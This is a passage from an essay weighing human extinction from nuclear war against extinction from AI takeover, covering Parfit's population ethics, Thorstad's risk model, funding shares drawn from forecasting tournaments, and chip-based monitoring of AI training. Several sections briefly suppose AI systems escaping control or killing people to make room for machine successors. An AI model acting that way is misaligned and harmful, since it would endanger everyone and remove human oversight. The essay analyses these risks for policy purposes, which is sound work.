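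People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. This is weak support for him, since people who are good at puzzles can still share a moral mistake. The committed group's answers are also hard to interpret, because many of its members had probably read Parfit or his followers.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that about two-thirds of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad, while between 6% and 9% thought it would be good. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of one American sample agreed that preventing it should be society's highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education,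 homelessness, and law and order.

The median American participant thought extinction would need to have a 30% chance of happening this century to be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Coleman and colleagues then gave some Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. The training changed neither the chance they required nor their priorities. Most people apparently don't set priorities this way, though whether they should is a separate question.

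### People who would never exist

An obvious objection to Parfit is that people who never exist lose nothing. He returns to it in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). Suppose everyone chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that makes having children impossible, and human history ends when they die. On what Parfit calls a narrow person-affecting principle, this outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one.

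Parfit replies with a case on a smaller scale. Clare can conceive a child now who will have a good life but die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. If she does not wait, her child has no complaint, because this child would never have existed if she had waited. Yet most people think Clare should wait. An outcome can therefore be worse without being worse for anyone.

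This reply defeats the narrow principle but does not show that extinction is a vast loss, because Clare will have one child either way, while extinction changes how many people ever live. Someone can believe that future people should have good lives, if there are any, without believing that there should be more of them. Parfit says that cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions.

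The alternatives also have problems. If every additional happy life makes the world better, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Judging a population by its average happiness avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but can make near-extinction look good. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a disease that sterilises almost everyone because there is only enough antidote for France. The French would have been the happiest people anyway. They become slightly less happy, but average happiness over the following centuries is higher than it would have been because nobody else is born. It would be absurd to call this an improvement. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided all these results but admitted in the book that he had not found one.

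On the person-affecting view, killing 99% of people in a nuclear war wrongs about 8.1 billion people, and killing the rest wrongs another 82 million. Each survivor matters as much as anyone else but no more, so on this view the first row of the table at the start of this section is right. People who care mainly about science, art and justice need not accept this, because extinction would end those projects even if nobody is worse off for never having been born.

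### Whether the future would be good

Losing a long future is bad only if that future would have been worth having. Some pessimists think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to create more lives. Parfit found this view fairly plausible for earlier centuries but thought our successors would be able to prevent most suffering.

A civilization able to prevent suffering might not do so. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might have excellent medicine and still treat most people cruelly. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the long future is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad. Its expected value is then a fifth of what it would be if a good future were certain, which is still enormous if the future is a million times larger than the present. Moderate doubt therefore doesn't overturn Parfit's ranking. Someone would have to expect the future to be close to worthless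 on balance, or worse, to reject it.

Some people reach that view by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Parfit objected to theories that limit the value of adding happy lives but not the badness of adding miserable ones. Such theories can imply that a huge population is bad even if only one person in ten billion suffers. Someone who expected the future to be bad could still oppose killing everyone, because people alive now have a right not to be killed.

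### Large stakes and small chances

Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. By that reasoning, a hospital's budget that would certainly save 1,000 people should go instead to an inventor whose device has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, and many think it shows a flaw in multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values.

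Defenders of Parfit can reply that the chances at issue are much larger than one in a trillion. Even the superforecasters' figure for extinction by nuclear weapons is hundreds of millions of times larger, and people buy fire insurance against risks of that size. But this is the total risk, which a single donor or official can usually change only slightly, so the objection has more force against a small grant than against a treaty between governments. Ignoring every small contribution would also be a mistake, because a thousand people who each lower a risk by 0.0001 percentage points together lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

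*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model. Its planner gives up a substantial share of consumption to avoid a growing extinction risk, even when the model caps that risk at 0.000001. The planner gives up most when AI makes the economy grow quickly and when the planner hardly discounts later benefits. Many philosophers reject discounting a benefit simply because it comes later.

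### Thorstad's argument

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as present people. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that high estimates of extinction risk weaken the case for reducing it, because if humanity avoids one disaster in a very dangerous world, another will probably kill it soon afterwards.

In his simplest model, each century of human life is worth v and carries an extinction risk r. If humanity gets through the present century, it gains v. As with any state risk, its chance of getting through is multiplied by 1 − r for each further century, so the total it can expect is v/r. Removing a cause of extinction that has a probability n this century, without changing any later risk, raises the chance of receiving that sum by n:

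gain = n × v / r

Suppose n is 0.001, Ord's figure for nuclear war. If the total risk r is one in six per century, the gain is 0.006v, or about seven months of human life. If r is 0.002, the gain is 0.5v, or fifty years. The same reduction in nuclear risk is worth 83 times as much when the total risk is lower. A high risk from AI, if it recurs every century, therefore lowers the long-term value of preventing nuclear war.

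The argument also casts doubt on Parfit's billion years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average extinction risk of about 1 in 14 million per century. At a risk of one in six per century, its expected future is only about six centuries, including this one. If the 99% war left this century and the next two with almost no value, it would destroy about 2.5 of those six centuries' worth of expected value, and killing the survivors would destroy the other 3.5. The second loss is still greater, but no longer by much.

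*High risk, low reward* tests several ways to avoid this result. Later centuries might be worth more, because more people live in them or live better. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. Growth raises both figures, but prevention is still worth less when the risk is higher. If every century is instead worth the same, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in all of them gains only five-ninths of v.

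The most promising escape is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4v, because humanity would be unlikely to reach safety even with the cut.

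Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would make it thousands of times safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that the danger in the model comes from consumption, when the main worry is new technology, and that the model assumes societies divide their resources optimally. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but a superintelligent machine that had conquered the Earth could probably reach Mars.

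He deliberately leaves out one reason, that AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is the most important possibility for comparing nuclear war with AI. The table gives the value of removing a 0.1% risk of extinction by nuclear war this century. It assumes that the nuclear risk returns at 0.1% in every later century, that AI is the only other danger, and that the two risks are independent.

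| Extinction risk from AI | Value of removing this century's nuclear risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1v |
| 10% this century, none later | 0.9v |
| 10% every century | 0.009v |

A single dangerous transition to AI hardly reduces the value of preventing nuclear war, while a permanent AI risk of the same size reduces it more than a hundredfold. Thorstad's formula is correct, so the dispute is about whether AI is a transition risk or a state risk. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to a single transition (second row) and 90% to a permanent risk (third row) should still value preventing nuclear war at about 0.1v, eleven times the figure for a permanent risk. Thorstad's argument is therefore a strong objection to treating the value of survival as practically unlimited, but a weaker one for anyone who thinks there is a reasonable chance that the danger will pass.

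### What machine successors would be worth

So far, extinction has counted as equally bad whatever its cause, but a machine takeover, unlike a nuclear war, may leave a successor. If the machines preserved a share s of the value that humanity's future would have had, extinction by takeover would lose only 1 − s of that value. On the superforecasters' figures, extinction by nuclear weapons would be the greater expected loss only if s exceeded about 80%.

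There is little reason to expect such a high figure from an unplanned takeover. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, includes the argument that value may depend on consciousness, in which case a world without it would be worth nothing. Nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious. Even if they were, developers train systems to do tasks well, which does not guarantee that the systems would be happy or care about art or justice.

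Some people nevertheless welcome succession, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the idea has gained momentum in recent years. One argument for it is that machines could be wiser and happier than people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that the hope that intelligence brings morality depends on several premises, including that humans would benefit if machines acted on true moral claims. But a powerful machine that wanted as much pleasure as possible might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them.

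*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses an extreme version from Bostrom in which a machine turns all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep our galaxy and the machine gets the rest. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, so even someone who cared only about pleasure would lose very little by letting humanity live.

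*Why I am not a successionist* rejects comparing futures by their total value. Its author would prefer a future for our actual descendants even if it contained less value by some objective measure, and would try to build a worthy successor only if extinction were nearly inevitable. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* replies that this position is hard to maintain. If people name what makes a life valuable, a machine might have more of it. If they say that everyone should pursue their own desires, then AI developers may pursue theirs, and the machines may follow.

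The reply supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A parent can admit that other people's children are cleverer or happier without agreeing to exchange their own. Similarly, anyone who thinks people have rights can value machine minds and still deny that those minds may kill people to make room for themselves. Machine successors could make the future after human extinction less empty, but killing people would be just as wrong.

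### Whether self-inflicted extinction is a distinct wrong

Parfit recalls that Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, called the destruction of mankind the greatest of all conceivable crimes. For a utilitarian, the crime is so great because it prevents so much happiness, but an asteroid could prevent just as much without anyone committing a crime. Parfit's people who live for a thousand years would also end human history without killing anyone. The loss of the future, the killing of living people and the guilt of whoever causes it therefore don't always occur together.

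A nuclear war that killed everyone would combine all three. Most of its victims would live in countries that had no part in the decision, and leaders would have chosen for years to keep the weapons ready. Blame is less clear in a machine takeover. The machine might not be the kind of thing that can be guilty, but its developers could be, if they knew the risk and went ahead without the consent of everyone they endangered.

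Guilt matters for deciding who has to act. Most people think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue, so nuclear states and AI companies each have a special duty to control their own warheads or systems. Someone who has built neither, and can prevent only one of two equally likely extinctions, has less reason to care about guilt, because the same people would die in either case.

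## How effort should be divided between the two dangers

A foundation with $10 million to give away has built neither warheads nor AI systems, so it can choose between the two dangers by what its money would achieve. The usual test, popular among effective altruists, has three parts. Scale is the harm that would disappear if somebody solved the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar buys, which is large when few people work on the problem. Multiplying them gives the good that an extra dollar does:

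harm avoided per dollar = total harm × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ dollars)

80,000 Hours applies the test to nuclear war in a profile based on figures from about 2024. It puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50% and the existential risk from one at about 1 in 10,000. It considers the problem somewhat tractable, warns that campaigners could make things worse, and ranks work on it below its highest priorities, which include AI.

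Work to reduce the nuclear danger has the better record of progress, since governments have dismantled more than four-fifths of the warheads that existed in 1986. But successes can be temporary. 80,000 Hours mentions an American decision in early 2023 not to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, but Congress ordered the programme to go ahead later that year. Work against machine takeover has no comparable record. Researchers can measure whether a safety method improves the behaviour of today's models, but not whether it would work on a system able to overpower people.

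### Who pays for what

Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues has fallen sharply. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that uses data from the Peace and Security Funding Map, gives $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. 80,000 Hours reports a smaller fall, from about $50 million a year to about $35 million.

The main cause was the departure of the MacArthur Foundation, which by its own estimate had provided about 45% of private grants to civil-society groups in the field. It announced the decision in 2021 and spent its last funds in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation's board no longer saw a way to reach the goal it had set in 2015 of ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. That goal was so ambitious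 that missing it is poor evidence about whether smaller grants did any good. Some donors remain, including Carnegie Corporation of New York, whose *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced awards to 20 organisations in January.

Governments spend far more, but much of it may not reduce the risk. When 80,000 Hours wrote its profile, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, had a budget of about $25 billion, including $19.8 billion for modernising weapons and about $2.5 billion for non-proliferation, counter-terrorism and emergency response. 80,000 Hours guesses that all governments together spend $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, but that this does only as much good as $1 billion of well-targeted work, because little of it goes towards preventing a large war between existing nuclear powers.

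Spending to prevent an AI catastrophe is harder to add up. The same profile gives only a minimum of $50 million a year from donors. Larger sums have followed. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of this work, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in a single round of grants. The British government started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. In October 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for medical research and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. AI companies also employ safety researchers, but some of them work on problems such as preventing offensive answers, which have little to do with takeover.

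Deciding which spending to count can change the result more than any new evidence. Suppose nuclear weapons can be expected to kill 38 million people this century, and each 1% increase in effort reduces that danger by 0.1%. The table shows how many lives another $1 million would save.

| What counts as existing effort | Yearly amount | Expected lives saved by another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Private grants | $35 million | 109,000 |
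| Well-aimed government work | $1 billion | 3,800 |
| All government work on nuclear risk | $10 billion | 380 |

The first row is hard to believe, because it would mean saving a life for about $9. Private groups do work that governments neglect, but other people are also trying to prevent a nuclear war, and the first row leaves them out. An estimate for AI that left out the companies' own researchers would be wrong for the same reason.

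### What the tournament's figures imply

The figure of 38 million comes from the superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament. With a world population N of 8.2 billion, a floor on expected deaths is

0.1 × N × P(catastrophe) + 0.9 × N × P(extinction)

The first term counts the tenth of humanity that any catastrophe kills by definition, and the second adds the other nine-tenths, who die only in an extinction. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 4% and of extinction at 0.074%, which gives 33 million plus 5 million expected deaths. For AI, their estimates of 2.13% and 0.38% give 17 million plus 28 million.

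The table repeats the calculation for each date in the tournament's questions, using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for nuclear weapons and the AI figures from its companion article. The experts are specialists in each danger.

| Deaths by | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI | Experts: nuclear | Experts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.2 million | 0.09 million | 9.7 million | 4.3 million |
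| 2050 | 16 million | 8 million | 37 million | 122 million |
| 2100 | 38 million | 46 million | 106 million | 320 million |

Both groups expected nuclear weapons to be the greater danger until 2030, and the superforecasters expected them to remain so until 2050. These forecasts are four years old, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so AI might become the greater danger sooner than they predicted.

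The superforecasters' ranking for 2100 is also fragile because the floor is calculated as if a catastrophe with survivors kills exactly 10% of people. If the average death toll is more than about 14%, or 1.15 billion people, nuclear weapons rank above AI. Some simulated wars between India and Pakistan leave more than 1.15 billion people without food, while others leave fewer. AI ranks first on the experts' figures whatever the death toll. If only extinction counts, both groups' figures put the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons.

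Even a fivefold lead does not mean that all the money should go to reducing the danger from AI. The first projects on any problem tend to be the best, so returns fall as spending grows. If each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original danger, and that fraction is equal for both dangers, the money is best divided in proportion to their scale. The table shows the share that would go to reducing the danger from nuclear weapons.

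| What counts | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths by 2050 | 66% | 23% |
| Deaths by 2100 | 46% | 25% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 16% | 15% |

These are shares of all spending, including what governments and companies already spend. If well-aimed nuclear work gets $1 billion a year and work against takeover gets less, the next dollar would go to work against takeover even with the 46% share in the second row.

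The tournament's participants may have reasoned in a similar way. The organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. AI received the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' final answers on the $50 billion, which put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The superforecasters apparently thought that nuclear weapons should get more money in total but that the next grant should go to AI.

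### Arguments about priority

People who think extinction is far worse than near-extinction usually put AI first. In a discussion with Vasco Grilo, Carl Shulman said that concern for future generations is a reason to prioritise AI risk and, to a lesser extent, biological risks. He had favoured giving nuclear risk less than 1% of the resources he would add for AI, not counting nuclear work that bears on AI.

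The best reply comes from Shulman's own argument about indirect risk, which implies that preventing a war also reduces the danger from AI. Shulman agrees that this would make an unusually effective way of preventing nuclear war worth funding, but he thinks such opportunities are extremely scarce. Grilo is more doubtful, because he thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best projects for limiting the direct damage of a war were also the best for protecting the long-term future. He argues that a donor who fears a permanent dictatorship should study how to prevent dictatorships. His objection is fair against a grant for studying crops in a nuclear winter, but weaker against a grant that makes war between the great powers less likely.

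Other people would judge spending on both dangers by what it costs to save a life, as a government judges a new road barrier. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, without appeal to the far future. They consider a set of measures that costs the United States $400 billion and lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill all 333 million Americans, the measures save 333,000 lives on average, at $1.2 million each. The US Department of Transportation is willing to spend more than $13 million to save a life.

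Voters can accept cost-benefit analysis without agreeing on how much to value people who do not yet exist. It also suits nuclear war, since most of the harm falls on people already alive. Grilo and Shulman would both use it to judge plans for feeding poor neutral countries after a war. Charities that prevent malaria save a life for roughly $5,000, so a $1 billion nuclear programme would have to save 200,000 lives to be as cost-effective. That is about 0.5% of the superforecasters' 38 million.

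A longtermist can reply that this method leaves out nearly everything that makes extinction special. The method also depends on probability estimates, so someone who accepts Grilo's estimate of extinction risk instead of the superforecasters' will get a very different answer for any measure whose main benefit is preventing extinction. The difference is smaller for measures that save people from an ordinary nuclear war, because the probability of such a war is less disputed.

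The case for putting nuclear war first is that nuclear weapons already exist and have been used in war, and thousands are ready to fire. The danger doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new kind of machine. 80,000 Hours puts a person's chance of dying in a nuclear war this century at roughly 1%, which it compares to the chance of being murdered. Nuclear war is also a state risk, meaning that the danger lasts as long as the weapons do, so delay adds to the total risk.

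The reply is that the long record of nuclear weapons makes their danger easier to estimate but doesn't make it larger. Delay may also do more harm with AI. If a government postpones nuclear work for ten years, it runs the present risk for ten more years and can then reduce it, but if it postpones work on controlling AI, somebody may have built a system it can't control by the time it starts. The strength of this reply depends on how soon such a system could exist.

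Some critics object to comparing the two dangers at all, because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from likelier harms such as surveillance, false arrests and lost jobs. In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on AI extinction, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday while the technology was already doing harm. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether such talk distracts people from immediate harms, using more than 10,000 American and British participants. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made participants more worried about that threat but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more whether or not they had read the headlines.

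This is good evidence that people can worry about both dangers. It is weaker evidence that parliaments and foundations can address both, because their time and money are limited and one bill or grant can displace another. Exaggerating the danger may do more damage in the case of nuclear war than in the case of machine takeover. If people believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone, storing food or building shelters seems pointless, even though these measures could save hundreds of millions of lives.

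### Measures for one danger and for several

Some measures help with only one danger. The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, and 80,000 Hours mentions proposed laws that would change this. Suppose a second person had to agree, and each of the two would wrongly believe one false alarm in 100. If they judged independently, both would believe only one in 10,000, but they would be looking at the same false data, so the improvement would be smaller. Better warning systems and more time to decide also make an accidental war less likely, but they would do little against a machine takeover. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, does almost nothing to prevent a war that people start.

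Other measures help with several dangers, though seldom equally.

| Measure | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer warheads | Reduces deaths and soot | No effect | Leaves a machine less to seize |
| Disease surveillance | Helps if attackers also release pathogens | Gives earlier warning | Helps if the machine uses a pathogen |
| Food reserves | Buy time to change crops | Help if farming or transport stops | Help only people the machine leaves alone |
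| Refuges | Protect a small group | Protect a small group if it is inside in time | Help only if the machine does not look for them |
| Crisis hotlines | Help leaders correct a false alarm | Speed up warnings of an outbreak | Let countries warn each other of an escaped system |

Warhead cuts have to be deep to prevent a famine. In Lili Xia's simulations, even a war in which 500 warheads hit cities leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

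Disease surveillance is probably the easiest shared measure to justify. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier has 32 times fewer cases. The laboratories that surveillance relies on are also useful against ordinary influenza every winter, so the money is not wasted if a catastrophic outbreak never happens.

Buying a year's food for everyone would cost about $375 billion at $250 a tonne, not counting storage. Taking that food off the market would be the larger difficulty. Even if governments spread the purchases over twenty years, they would remove about 5% of the world's food each year, which would raise prices and could kill poor people now. Smaller reserves make more sense, together with plans for producing food with little sunlight.

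Refuges show most clearly how the choice of goal matters. Suppose a sealed shelter for 1,000 people costs $100 million and has a 0.1% chance of saving their lives. On average it saves one life for $100 million, so it would fail any ordinary cost-benefit test. But if those 1,000 were the last people alive, they could rebuild humanity. Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges fail the ordinary test, but they think many citizens would pay a modest amount for humanity's future anyway.

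A hotline is inexpensive, but it is useful only if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after messages between them had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Shared measures are attractive to anyone who is unsure which danger is greater. On the superforecasters' figures for 2100, a measure that removed 0.6% of each danger would save about 500,000 lives on average, compared with about 460,000 for one that removed 1% of the AI danger alone. But the table's shared measures mostly help people survive a disaster. A hostile machine could undo that help, so preventing a takeover still requires work on AI itself.

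### Nuclear arms control as a model for AI

An agreement to slow AI development would be work of this kind, and its supporters often compare it to nuclear arms control. The most successful nuclear treaties limited things that people could count. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines in harbour, and under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases.

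Training the most advanced AI systems also leaves physical traces. It takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, filled with chips that only a few companies can make. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor training through these chips. Governments would keep a register of who owns them. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model it was training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the training to check that the recorded process produced the saved copies. A developer who trained a forbidden model on thousands of chips would have to falsify the record or hide the chips.

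The scheme would be harder to maintain than a missile count. The same chips also run hospital software and online shops, so nobody can simply ban them. Training methods also improve, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a fixed limit permits the equivalent of 81 times as much training after four years. A thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks, which is impossible with a warhead. Developers would also fear that inspectors might steal their methods.

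Inspectors need time as well as access. If they have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project, they have a 72% chance of finding one that takes a year, but only a 27% chance of finding one that takes three months. Slower AI development would therefore make cheating easier to catch, provided secret projects were slower too.

As of autumn 2026, politicians have not yet taken up these problems. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the AI incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September to a nuclear hotline. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the two countries' AI dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*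 (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Nothing announced so far limits how any company trains a model or lets anyone inspect a data centre.

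The nuclear precedents suggest that such steps can lead to more, but slowly. The 1963 hotline came only weeks before a treaty against most nuclear tests, but nine years before the first limits on long-range missiles. Ozimek (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the United States and the Soviet Union first jointly declared in November 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won. They signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles two years later. Their negotiators were already at work in Geneva when they made the declaration, whereas the three leaders who repeated it in Shenzhen announced no arms-control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

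China has refused three-way talks on nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could make the same objection to a limit on AI. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, and a freeze at present levels would preserve that gap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. These controls might slow Chinese developers and help the United States keep track of the chips, but they also give China a reason to build chips that no foreign register would cover.

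An AI agreement might be easier than a disarmament agreement in one respect. A state's own missiles mostly threaten other countries, so it gives up some protection when it destroys them. A Chinese or American AI system that escaped control would endanger its own country at least as much as the other, so each government has a reason to restrain its own developers even if the other does not.
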